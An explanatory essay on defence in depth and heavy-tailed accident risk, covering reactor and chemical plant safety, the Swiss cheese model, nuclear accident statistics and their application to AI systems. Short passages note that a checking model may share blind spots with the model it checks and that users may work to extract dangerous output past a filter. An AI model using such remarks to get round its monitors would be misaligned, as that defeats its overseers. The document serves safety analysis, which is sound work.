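# Defence in Depth and Rare Extreme Failures: From Safety Engineering to AI Systems

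## Hazards, layers and expected harm

Defence in depth protects people from a dangerous technology with several safeguards, one behind another. Each safeguard, or layer, is a device, program, procedure or person that can stop an accident or limit its harm. An accident hurts someone only if more than one layer fails. American engineers built the method into the first plutonium reactors in the 1940s, and designers of power stations, chemical plants, airliners and computer networks have since adopted it. AI researchers now propose it for their own systems. It matters most where accidents are rare and very large, because a long period of normal operation gives little warning of the worst accident.

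### A vessel under pressure

A chemical reaction gives off heat inside a closed steel vessel, and a pump sends cooling water around the vessel. If the pump stops, the contents get hotter, the reaction speeds up and the pressure rises until the steel tears. The rising pressure is the hazard, a condition that could cause harm. The stopped pump is a failure, which means that a part has stopped doing its job.

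Three layers stand between the failure and a rupture. First, an alarm sounds and an operator shuts off the chemical feed. If the operator misses the alarm, an automatic trip closes the feed at a somewhat higher pressure. If the trip also fails, a relief valve opens and vents the vessel. Engineers describe each layer by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed.

Frequency is how often an outcome occurs, and severity is how much damage it does. Expected harm is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of probability times severity. Some invented figures illustrate how these quantities combine: the pump stops once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the trip and the relief valve each fail once in a hundred demands.

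| Outcome | Frequency per year | Severity | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trip works and the plant loses a batch | 1 in 100 | $50,000 | $500 |
| The relief valve opens and vapour escapes | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $100 |
| The vessel ruptures | 1 in 1 million | $500 million | $500 |

No manager of this plant should expect to see a rupture, but ruptures contribute about as much expected harm as all the lost batches together. The estimate of their frequency multiplies the layers' failure probabilities, which assumes that the failures are independent. When a shared cause makes several layers fail, the result is called a common-cause failure. For example, if the same sticky residue blocks both the trip's pressure sensor and the relief valve's inlet, the valve might fail in one of every ten cases where the trip has already failed. Ruptures would then be ten times as frequent,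 and their share of the expected harm would rise from a little under half to about nine-tenths.

Expected harm also needs a common unit, and choosing one involves values as well as engineering. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask how to weigh many small harms, such as distress among chatbot users, against the risk that an AI-controlled chemical plant causes pollution and injury, a question that no formula settles. They also warn that a minor risk may become intolerable when a product repeats it on a vast scale. This is the opposite of the vessel's case, since the severity is small and the frequency is enormous.

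### Safety and security

Bloomfield and Rushby come to AI from the assurance of critical software such as flight controls, where "safety" has a narrower meaning than it has among AI researchers. There, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, while security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. A vessel that bursts and poisons the neighbourhood is a safety problem, while an intruder who changes the trip's pressure setting is a security problem.

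Safety and security overlap, since an intruder may cause the same explosion as an accident. Britain's National Protective Security Authority uses the slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe". With AI systems the overlap is hard to avoid. A language model may give dangerous instructions because it has made an error or because a user has worked hard to extract them, and the same output filter may have to catch both. Writers on AI therefore use "safety" to cover a wide range of harms, whoever or whatever causes them.

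That convenience causes a problem when someone wants to count layers. An attacker who gets past one layer can study the next for weak points, whereas a pump failure is not aimed at the relief valve's weak point. A failure probability measured under accidental conditions is therefore a poor guide to how a layer will perform under attack.

The classical definition also ties safety to where and how a system is used. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and it judges software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, criticise the shift in attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". On their view, a model's safety cannot be judged without knowing where it will work.

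### From trenches to reactors

The term "defence in depth" comes from warfare. An army that defends in depth makes the attacker cross several positions in turn instead of relying on a single strong front line. Wellock (2016), the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the phrase to the French and German trench systems of the First World War. The engineers who ran the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, borrowed the military language and spoke of "lines of defense". These included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup supplies of cooling and power. In case the backup shutdown system failed, they also had a "last ditch" shutdown device that would have wrecked the reactor to save the people working on it.

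The idea appeared in official documents before the name did. In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, an NRC history, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) find the earliest statement of it in a March 1956 letter to the US Congress, in which the acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission proposed to make accidents improbable and to contain any that still happened. Wellock finds the phrase itself in a 1958 Hanford description, and credits a 1965 letter by Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, with applying it to civilian reactors.

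The fire at Windscale, in north-west England, happened between those dates, in October 1957. The reactor made plutonium for weapons. Air cooled its graphite core and left through a tall chimney. Hampshire (2025) recounts in *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* that the physicist John Cockcroft suggested filters for the chimneys, in case burning uranium released radioactive material. The builders took up the suggestion so late that they had to fit the filters on top of finished chimneys, and engineers mocked the filters as "Cockcroft's follies". When the core overheated, the operators turned up the cooling fans, but the core was already on fire and the extra air fed it. Carbon dioxide failed to put the fire out. By Hampshire's account, water also failed. The flames died down after the operators shut off the fans. The release of radioactive material was bad, but it would have been far worse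 without the filters.

Hampshire credits the Windscale fire with inspiring later studies of reactor risk, though the idea of several layers was already in the 1956 letter. The fans at Windscale are as instructive as the filters. The fans were meant to protect the core, but they made the fire worse because the operators were responding to a different accident from the one they had.

Later nuclear doctrine developed in stages. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how designers first placed successive physical layers between radioactive material and the outside world, then found that those layers needed protection themselves. The scheme expanded from three levels of defence to five, the last being emergency response outside the plant. France had its own approach, the "barriers method", which relied on a series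 of leaktight enclosures. *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017) describes how French engineers merged it with the American approach when they built their first pressurised-water reactors under an American licence.

The definition of defence in depth never quite settled. Drouin and colleagues quote the phrase "successive compensatory measures" from one NRC document and "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense" from another. Only the second wording requires independence, so a plant whose layers all draw on one power supply could satisfy the first but not the second.

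Other industries adapted the idea to their own hazards. *Defense in depth* (Garbolino and Guarnieri, 2012) applied it to industrial sites that French law classifies as environmental risks. Civil aviation has a rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a false reading from one sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the failure to deal with that single fault as an egregious lapse. In network security, the hazard is an opponent, much as it was in the idea's military origin. The US National Security Agency promoted defence in depth to protect networks, with locks and guards around the machines, encryption and access controls inside them, and rules for the staff.

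### The Swiss cheese model

Most people who learn about defence in depth today see it pictured as slices of cheese. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the picture to a pub in 1987. James Reason, an English psychologist who studied everyday mistakes, was trying to work out how accidents happen in organisations. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a napkin, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-accident investigator, later suggested depicting them as cheese.

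Reason (2000) simplified the scheme for doctors in *Human error*, a paper in the *British Medical Journal*, and this version became famous. Each slice stands for a layer, and the holes are weaknesses that keep opening, closing and moving. One hole seldom matters, but a loss occurs when holes in many layers briefly line up and let the hazard through.

Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and may lie dormant for years. In the chemical plant, an operator who silences the alarm commits an active failure. A budget cut that leaves both the trip and the relief valve untested creates a latent condition, which opens holes in two layers at once.

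Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of the model, objects that it assumes the layers are independent and leaves the alignment of the holes partly to chance. The picture does suggest this, but Reason wrote that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. If so, a second operator who checks the first may make the same mistake. Reason's 1993 version of the diagram also had a separate arrow for management decisions that directly weaken the defences. The famous later drawing omits that arrow, so readers who see only that drawing could understandably assume the layers are independent.

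Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, showed an unlabelled drawing of the Swiss cheese model to health professionals who were comfortable with the model and asked what its parts meant. They recognised a slice as a protective layer and a hole as a failure. But only 30% identified an active error as a hole, and few chose adding a layer as a way to make the system safer.

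Critics also fault the model for showing an accident as a straight line through the layers, when causes and effects in a real organisation act on one another. Larouzee and Le Coze answer that it moved attention from the blamed individual to the whole system, including senior managers. Reason wrote with colleagues in 2006 that no crucial experiment could refute the model, and that he had never intended it as a scientific model of that sort. It contains no probabilities, including any for how often holes align. Anyone who multiplies the layers' failure rates, as in the table above, adds the assumption that the layers fail independently, which needs separate evidence.

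### Learned components

An engineer can explain that a relief valve opens because the pressure on its disc exceeds the force of a spring, but no such explanation exists for the behaviour of a learned component. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training program repeatedly feeds it examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. The trained network may perform very well, but its developers can inspect every number and still be unable to say what it will do with an input they have not tried.

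A language model is a learned component that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a score z_i for every token *i* in its vocabulary. The probability of token *i* is then exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens *j*. Raising the number T, called the temperature, shifts probability from the top-scoring tokens to less likely ones. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text as input.

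The same query can therefore yield a harmless answer a thousand times and a dangerous one the next time. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one output sampled for it shows a specified unwanted behaviour. If that probability is one in a million, a tester who samples a thousand answers will almost certainly not see the behaviour, but ten million uses of the query will produce it about ten times. Always choosing the top-scoring token removes the randomness, but failures can still occur, and they then depend entirely on which queries people send.

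Those queries change, which can cause distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a learned component was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. For example, a camera system trained on dry roads may encounter snow, or a chatbot tested on short questions in English may be used for a long exchange in another language. Engineers call the conditions in which a system has been designed and shown to work its operating domain. The makers of a relief valve can calculate this domain from the valve's materials and dimensions, but developers of a neural network must largely infer it from tests. Outside its operating domain, the network usually keeps producing fluent output with no sign that anything has changed.

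This is why Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, would put as little trust as possible in the learned component. Classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of any critical part, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would guard the learned component with simpler, better-understood components that check it while it runs and can override it.

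### Two questions

Whether such an arrangement is worthwhile depends first on which failures cause most of the expected harm. If they are frequent and small, ordinary testing and repair will find and fix many of them. If a few extreme failures account for most of the harm, as the rupture did once the vessel's layers shared a weakness, then a good average record is poor evidence of safety.

The other question is whether layers made of learned components protect in the way engineered layers do. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) takes nuclear defence in depth as a model for AI but notes that AI systems fail in more varied ways than reactors, and that the failure probabilities of their safeguards are harder to assess. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends "multiple independent and overlapping layers" for general-purpose AI, but says they are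 unlikely to be enough on their own. Its example is infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together cut the risk substantially. Those measures work by different physical means, so a badly fitting mask does not weaken a vaccine. But a language model and a second model that checks its answers may have learned from much the same text, so a question that misleads one may also mislead the other.

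## Why rare extreme failures can dominate expected harm

Extreme failures dominate expected harm when severity rises faster than frequency falls. In the pressure vessel example, a rupture is a hundred times rarer than an opening of the relief valve but does five hundred times as much harm, so ruptures add five times as much expected harm. Whether this is true of a real technology depends on the tail of its loss distribution, which contains the largest and rarest losses.

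### Thin and heavy tails

The exponential distribution is the usual example of a thin tail. The probability that a loss X exceeds some amount x is

P(X > x) = exp(−x / m),

where m is the mean loss. If the mean is $1 million, about one loss in 22,000 exceeds $10 million, and about one in 485 million exceeds $20 million.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially as the values grow. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, contrast body weight with wealth. Adding one person to a crowd barely changes its total weight, because nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. But it can greatly change the crowd's total wealth, because one person can own more than the poorest two billion people together.

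The simplest heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution, or power law. For losses above a minimum u,

P(X > x) = (u / x)^alpha.

The exponent alpha is the tail index, and a smaller alpha means a heavier tail. At alpha = 1.2, a loss ten times larger is about 16 times rarer, whether the losses compared are $1 million and $10 million or $1 billion and $10 billion. The mean is alpha × u / (alpha − 1). It grows without limit as alpha falls towards 1 and is infinite when alpha is 1 or below, so the average loss never converges as more losses are recorded.

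Statisticians rely on these two shapes because of a theorem in extreme value theory. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) explains that, for a broad range of unbounded distributions, the part above a high enough threshold is approximately exponential or Pareto. The theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be, and a short accident record may not reach it.

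### The share of the worst events

A short calculation gives the share of total harm that comes from the worst fraction q of events. In a Pareto distribution those are the losses above u × q^(−1/alpha). The tail has the same shape at every scale, so losses above any threshold average alpha / (alpha − 1) times that threshold. Multiplying this average by q and dividing by the overall mean leaves

share of total harm = q^(1 − 1/alpha), for alpha above 1.

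| Distribution of losses | Share of the worst 1% | Share of the worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Pareto, alpha = 3 | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Pareto, alpha = 2 | 10% | 1% |
| Pareto, alpha = 1.5 | 22% | 4.6% |
| Pareto, alpha = 1.2 | 46% | 22% |
| Pareto, alpha = 1.1 | 66% | 43% |

A heavy tail in the formal sense is not enough to make extremes dominate expected harm. At alpha = 3, the worst 1% of events account for a slightly smaller share of expected harm than they do under an exponential distribution. Extremes begin to dominate as alpha approaches 1, where small differences in alpha change their share greatly.

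Accidents that escalate in stages can produce a Pareto tail. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, model an accident as a cascade. At each stage it either stops or, with probability b, breaks through to the next stage and does more damage. They let the damage vary from stage to stage, but the algebra is short if each stage multiplies the loss by the same factor L. An accident then reaches L^n times its original size with probability b^n, which is a stepped Pareto tail with

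alpha = ln(1/b) / ln(L).

If an accident has one chance in five of getting ten times worse at every stage, alpha is about 0.7.

In this model, each stage contributes b × L times as much expected harm as the one before it. A layer that fails once in a hundred demands is reliable enough if its failure makes the loss twenty times worse, because b × L is then 0.2 and the next stage contributes only a fifth as much expected harm. For the vessel's relief valve, however, b × L is 5, so the last stage contributes five times as much expected harm as the one before it.

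### Averages and clean records

Suppose that losses follow a Pareto distribution with alpha = 1.2 and a minimum of $1 million. The mean is $6 million, but 88% of losses fall below the mean, compared with 63% in an exponential distribution. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, puts the share below the mean at 92% for the power law behind the saying that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth.

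An analyst who collects 100 of these losses has a 37% chance of finding none from the worst 1%. The average loss in such a record is about $3.2 million, little more than half the true mean. A few other records contain an enormous loss, which puts their averages far above the true mean. These errors cancel over all possible records, but the analyst has only one, and its average is probably too low. As the record grows, the chance that its average is below the true mean approaches 1/alpha, which is 83% here.

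More data helps, but very slowly when the tail is heavy. Cutting the typical error of an average to a tenth takes 100 times as many events under a thin tail, but a million times as many at alpha = 1.2.

Taleb recommends estimating alpha from the whole record and calculating the mean from that estimate. This uses the many moderate losses to inform the estimate of large ones that have not happened yet. It is better than averaging the recorded losses, but the result is still sensitive to small errors in alpha when alpha is near 1. With 100 events and an estimate of 1.2, the standard error of alpha is about 0.12. Raising alpha by one standard error gives a mean of $4.1 million, while lowering it by one gives $13.5 million. The method also assumes that the largest accidents continue the pattern of the moderate ones.

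A clean record is even weaker evidence. If some experts expect a technology to cause a $100 billion accident once in a hundred years and others expect one once in a thousand, their estimates of expected harm are $1 billion and $100 million a year. The probability of thirty years without an accident is 74% on the first view and 97% on the second, so such a record shifts the odds towards the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.3. One accident in those thirty years would shift the odds towards the higher estimate by a factor of almost eight. Taleb makes the same point about wars. A quiet decade is little evidence that violence has declined, while a single very large war can show that an earlier estimate was too low.

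### Frequency-consequence curves

Reactor engineers once asked whether a plant could survive the worst "credible" accident, but they disagreed about which accidents were credible. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British safety engineer, proposed instead to plot the size of a radioactive release against its frequency and draw a limit line across the graph. The line was steep enough that a release ten times larger had to be more than ten times rarer.

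A modern frequency-consequence curve plots the yearly frequency of accidents that cause at least a given loss, with both axes logarithmic. A Pareto tail appears as a straight line with slope −alpha, while a thin tail bends downwards. Accidents between $10 billion and $100 billion add more expected harm than those between $1 billion and $10 billion if the slope is shallower than −1 across both ranges, and less if it is steeper.

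Engineers calculate such curves by probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). They list the events that could start an accident, trace what follows if each layer works or fails, and assign a probability to every branch. Sornette and colleagues compared PSA estimates with the historical record. For light-water reactors, the most common type, the estimates ranged from one case of core damage per 100,000 reactor-years to one per 10,000. Even the higher rate implies only about one case in the history of nuclear power up to 2012. There were actually three to five, depending on how one counts the three damaged reactors at Fukushima.

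They concede that such small numbers prove little, so they added smaller events, using 99 nuclear incidents that the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool had compiled. The recorded losses lay close to a straight line with alpha about 0.7, whereas the PSA curve bent down. Recorded losses above $1 billion were about a hundred times as frequent as predicted. Part of the gap may exist because the recorded losses include lost production as well as damage.

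### 174 nuclear accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, enlarged the record to 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014. They counted any unintended event at a nuclear energy facility, from uranium mine to power station, that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. Each accident's cost included property damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and insurance claims, plus $6 million for every death. Because small accidents often go unreported, they estimated accident frequency and the tail of the cost distribution from accidents costing more than $20 million.

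Fukushima caused $166 billion in damage, nearly 60% of the total for all accidents in the database. Including it raises the average cost per accident from roughly $640 million to about $1.6 billion. An analyst who calculated the average in February 2011 would have had an estimate that was too low by a factor of 2.5 a month later.

The accident rate also fell from the 1970s, with a drop after Chernobyl in 1986, and then levelled off at two or three per thousand reactors a year, or about one a year worldwide. The distribution of losses changed around the time of the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979. Wheatley and colleagues compared 44 losses from before 1980 with 59 from after it, and found that the median fell from $283 million to $77 million while the tail grew much heavier. Before 1980 the tail fell off exponentially. After 1980 a Pareto distribution with alpha of about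 0.55 fitted well, and the estimate stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 for thresholds from $20 million to $1 billion.

A statistical test found that a difference this large would have a 1.5% chance of occurring if both periods had followed the same distribution. The test does not show what caused the change. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents, and that operators also began to report more small ones. They raise the possibility that the same reforms made extreme accidents more likely, but offer no direct evidence. The reforms were meant to improve American control rooms, whereas the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design.

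An alpha of 0.55 implies an infinite mean, but this result depends on treating the years after 1980 separately. When Wheatley and colleagues pooled all the years, a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, fitted better than a single Pareto. A lognormal has a finite mean, but with the spread they estimated, the worst 1% of losses above $20 million would still account for about 60% of the total.

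### Dragon kings

A Pareto curve fitted to ordinary accidents may still underestimate the largest ones. Sornette uses the term "dragon king" for an extreme event that follows a different distribution from smaller events, usually because some mechanism has amplified it. In a reactor, this amplification could begin when operators lose control and one failure sets off the next.

The evidence is clearest for radiation. Wheatley and colleagues used a logarithmic scale on which each step means ten times more radioactivity. Four accidents (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union) scored between 7.3 and 8.0. The highest score among the other large accidents they list is 5.2, a release over a hundred times smaller than the smallest of those four. A model that treated the top four as a separate cluster fitted the data better than one that did not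 (p = 0.04). The corresponding test on dollar losses gave weaker evidence, with p-values around 0.1.

A dragon-king regime in nuclear accidents is plausible, but the data do not establish it firmly. The radiation test used only 15 events, and one of the four dragon kings is doubtful. Sornette and colleagues had earlier left Three Mile Island out of their count of large releases because little radioactive gas and iodine escaped. Wheatley and Sornette also found that such tests are highly sensitive to the distribution the analyst assumes for the ordinary events.

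### Objections and later estimates

PSA specialists answer that statisticians misread PSA results. Most assessments cover only normal operation, or only accidents that begin inside the plant, so nobody should treat them as forecasts for the world's reactors. Reactors also differ from one another, and operators change them after each accident. After Three Mile Island, for example, plants acquired full-scale control-room simulators and new emergency instructions. The specialists therefore argue that accidents from different decades do not form one population. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns in firms' losses even though firms also learn from their mistakes.

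The first objection explains much of the gap between prediction and record, but it also means that PSA results do not measure total risk. Assessors also cannot prove that their list of possible accidents is complete. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) note in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that the US regulator's models missed 30% of the significant near-accidents at American plants between 2000 and 2010.

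Later versions of the database confirm that a few accidents account for most of the damage, but their cost estimates for each accident differ. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) attributes 84% of the damage from 216 events to Chernobyl and Fukushima. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) estimates an even chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, up from 50 years in its first preprint.

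Two of the three then helped to build a new database of 870 civilian events, which they consider much better than the old one. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that Chernobyl, Fukushima and Three Mile Island account for about 80% of the total cost. The estimate for Three Mile Island rises from $2.8 billion in the 2015 figures to between $110 billion and $225 billion, nearly all of it for safety improvements that regulators required at other plants. The estimate for Chernobyl rises from $32 billion to at least $213 billion, and Fukushima's share of the total falls from nearly 60% to about a third. Harm is still concentrated in a few accidents after these changes, but any precise value of alpha depends on decisions about what to count as a cost of an accident.

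Core damage has become less frequent. Rose and Sweeting (2016) counted past core melts and estimated a rate of one per 3,704 reactor-years, with little or no sign of learning. But core melts are too few to reveal a trend. The 2018 precursor study looked at events that would have damaged a core if something else had also failed, and added up the probabilities of that happening. By this measure, the American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to less than one in 10,000 reactor-years, in line with current figures from probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). The method takes those probabilities from PSA models, so it is only partly independent of them, and it may miss very rare accidents beyond what designers planned for.

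The same study multiplied a frequency of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years by a mean cost of $100 billion per accident. That gives $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, several times less than the estimated external cost of fossil fuels. The $100 billion figure is the weak point, because a heavy tail makes the mean cost hard to estimate.

More recent work still finds heavy tails. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, report a Pareto distribution for the severity of precursors, with a dragon-king regime above it. They attribute 95% of the risk to causes outside the plant and calculate that designing against those causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years worldwide. Pázsit and Avdic (2026), in *Search for Scaling Laws in Nuclear and Radiological Events*, conclude more cautiously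 that the severity of nuclear events "may follow a power law".

### Tail measures and upper bounds

Since the mean can hide the tail, risk managers also use measures of the tail itself. One is value at risk, the loss that only a stated fraction of outcomes exceed. In the 2015 nuclear model, the yearly loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded ranges from $54 billion to $332 billion, depending on the accident rate and on whether the model includes dragon kings. But value at risk doesn't measure how large the losses above that threshold are. Two plants can have the same value at risk even if the worst accident would destroy a building at one and a city at the other.

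Conditional value at risk, or expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. At the 1% level, it is about 1.2 times the value at risk for an exponential distribution and six times for a Pareto distribution with alpha = 1.2. For a Pareto distribution with alpha of 1 or below, it is infinite. It captures extreme losses better than value at risk does, but it is hard to estimate because the events it averages are missing from most records.

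Real losses do have an upper limit, if only because the world is finite. A limit makes the mean finite as well. For a Pareto distribution between u and a cap c,

mean = alpha / (1 − alpha) × (c^(1−alpha) − u^(1−alpha)) / (u^(−alpha) − c^(−alpha)), for alpha below 1.

With alpha = 0.55 and losses starting at $20 million, capping losses at Fukushima's cost gives a mean of $1.4 billion per accident. A cap ten times higher gives $4.0 billion, and one a hundred times higher gives $11.3 billion. With an extra-heavy "dragon-king" tail, Wheatley and colleagues calculated means of $1.5 billion, $5.4 billion and $20.5 billion for the same three caps. (Their table labels the two sets the other way round, but their formula gives this order.) Since the model predicts about one such accident a year, these means are also rough estimates of yearly expected harm. Nobody has observed the true cap, and changing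 it across this range raises the estimate about eightfold without the dragon-king tail and about fourteenfold with it.

Averaging would be impractical even if the cap were known. With the lowest cap, the standard deviation is six times the mean, so an average accurate to within about 10% would require about 3,600 accidents, or 3,600 years at the present rate. Lowering the cap is usually more useful than estimating it, for example by adding a layer that limits the damage after an accident has begun.

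### Weitzman and Nordhaus

Economists have argued about the same difficulty in climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that a heavy tail can overwhelm cost-benefit analysis. Even if future economic growth follows a bell curve, economists must estimate the curve's width from limited data. Accounting for uncertainty in that estimate changes the forecast's thin tail into a power-law tail.

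In the usual economic models, an extra dollar is worth more to the poor than to the rich, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman asked how much society should give up today to secure one more unit of consumption in the future. The answer is an average over all possible futures, including ruinous ones. As those futures get worse, the value of the extra unit rises faster than their probability falls, so the average is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He did not conclude that society should spend everything on the climate. An analyst can avoid an infinite answer by bounding the worst loss, but the recommendation then depends heavily on the bound.

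William Nordhaus of Yale replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be heavy enough, and the value of extra consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, the second condition means that a society would give up almost all its wealth to remove a tiny risk of total ruin, and no society acts that way. Nordhaus also tried extreme values in his own model of climate and the economy. The model produced a collapse only when several conditions occurred together, including a climate very sensitive to carbon dioxide, damages that rise steeply with temperature, and governments that fail to respond as the evidence comes in.

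Weitzman accepted that the infinity should not be taken literally, but argued that reasonable analysts can choose different bounds and reach very different policies, as the capped nuclear means illustrate. Nordhaus is more persuasive where physical limits or a later response bound the loss. A chemical plant, for example, holds a known quantity of poison, and an engineer can calculate roughly how far it would spread. Weitzman's concern is more persuasive when nobody can justify a bound.

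Taleb, Read and colleagues go further than Weitzman and reject cost-benefit analysis for harm that is global and irreversible, which they call ruin. A one-in-10,000 risk of ruin looks acceptable if taken once, but after 10,000 repetitions the chance of ruin is 63%, and it approaches certainty as repetitions continue. They would forbid such risks whatever the benefits, but they don't count nuclear energy among them because they consider its harm comparatively limited. The repetition argument is sound if the risk stays constant and the repetitions do not end. The prohibition is harder to apply, because refusing a technology may also carry some risk of ruin. If ruin is treated as infinitely bad, the expected harm is infinite either way, which gives no basis for choosing.

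### When the tail does not dominate

Many harms have thin tails. Taleb, Read and colleagues point out that no single day could account for 99% of a year's heart attacks. Heart attacks in different people are largely independent, so a few years of records give a good estimate of the yearly total. Past averages also give good estimates for harms with a low maximum size, and for heavy-tailed harms with alpha well above 2.

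Many small harms can also add up to more expected harm than a heavy tail. Wheatley and colleagues make this point at the end of their 2015 study, citing the World Health Organization's estimate that fine-particle air pollution kills seven million people a year without any accident. The same applies to software with many users. A chatbot whose bad advice costs a million people a dollar each day does $365 million of harm a year, which equals the expected annual harm from a $365 billion accident that happens once in a thousand years. The developer can measure these daily losses, but has to forecast how often a model will produce failures too rare to appear in tests.

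The developer's measurements are a good guide only while errors are largely independent. If one faulty update makes the system give every user the same dangerous advice on the same day, the million small harms become a single large one, and the average of the preceding days would not have predicted it.

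## How protective layers are designed and credited

A protective layer can reduce expected harm by making accidents rarer or less severe. Engineers credit a layer when they lower their estimate of the risk to account for either effect. Nuclear power, the chemical industry and civil aviation each have their own rules for crediting layers.

### The five nuclear levels

A typical water-cooled reactor holds its radioactive material inside four nested layers: the fuel pellets, the metal cladding around them, the vessel and pipes that contain the cooling water, and the containment building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sorts everything that protects those four into five levels. One level can include many layers, such as pumps, written procedures and trained operators. The levels in the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) are, in outline:

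| Level | Aim | Main means | What has already gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation | Siting, cautious design, good construction, training, maintenance | Nothing |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Control systems, alarms, inspections | A part or a person has failed |
| 3 | Keep an accident from damaging the core | Emergency cooling and other safety systems | The control systems have not stopped the deviation |
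| 4 | Limit a severe accident and protect the containment | Extra equipment, accident-management guidelines | The safety systems have failed, or the accident is worse than they can handle |
| 5 | Protect people from a large release | Monitoring, shelter, evacuation, food controls | Radioactive material has escaped |

Each level is designed for the failure of the one before it. Level 2 deals with the faults that careful construction will not prevent. If a pump slows and the coolant warms, for example, automatic controls reduce the reactor's power before the temperature reaches the point at which the safety systems act. Level 3 takes over when those controls are not enough, such as when a coolant pipe breaks. Its safety systems start automatically, so the outcome does not depend on what the operators do in the first confused minutes.

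Level 3 covers only accidents the designers planned for, while Level 4 extends to more severe ones and relies on staff having time to respond. The IAEA's advisers pointed out in their 1996 report that most severe accidents develop slowly, so staff can work out what has happened, restore equipment or improvise with any source of fresh water. Level 5 applies when all of this has failed, and much of the response is then up to local and national authorities, whom the plant's operator does not control.

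Each level allows for the failure of the one before it but relies on that failure being rare. An emergency pump that works 99 times in 100 may be adequate if a pipe breaks once in a thousand years, since the core then goes without cooling once in 100,000 years. If a pipe broke every month, the same pump would leave the core without cooling about once in eight years.

The IAEA wants the levels to be independent as far as is "reasonably practicable", especially Levels 3 and 4. Its advisers argued in 1996 that with several independent levels, no single one has to be extremely reliable, so engineers can learn from ordinary experience how often each one fails. With fewer levels, each would have to fail so rarely that hardly anyone would observe a failure. The advisers also said that operators may not run a reactor with one level missing on the grounds that the others remain, and that designers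 may not rely on accident management to make up for a weak design.

For a few failures, an independent second level of defence isn't feasible. The advisers give the example of a sudden rupture of the reactor's pressure vessel. Designers therefore take several precautions to prevent the rupture, including choosing the steel carefully, building in extra strength and inspecting the vessel regularly.

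### Design-basis events

Design-basis events are the accidents that a plant's safety systems must handle. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the design basis as the worst conditions in its environment that a system has to cope with. Designers cannot analyse every possible accident, so they group those that would affect the plant in similar ways and choose the most demanding case in each group. A broken coolant pipe, for instance, determines how much water the emergency pumps must deliver. The designers then show, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that the safety systems would protect the core. They do not need to calculate how likely the accident is for this part of the analysis.

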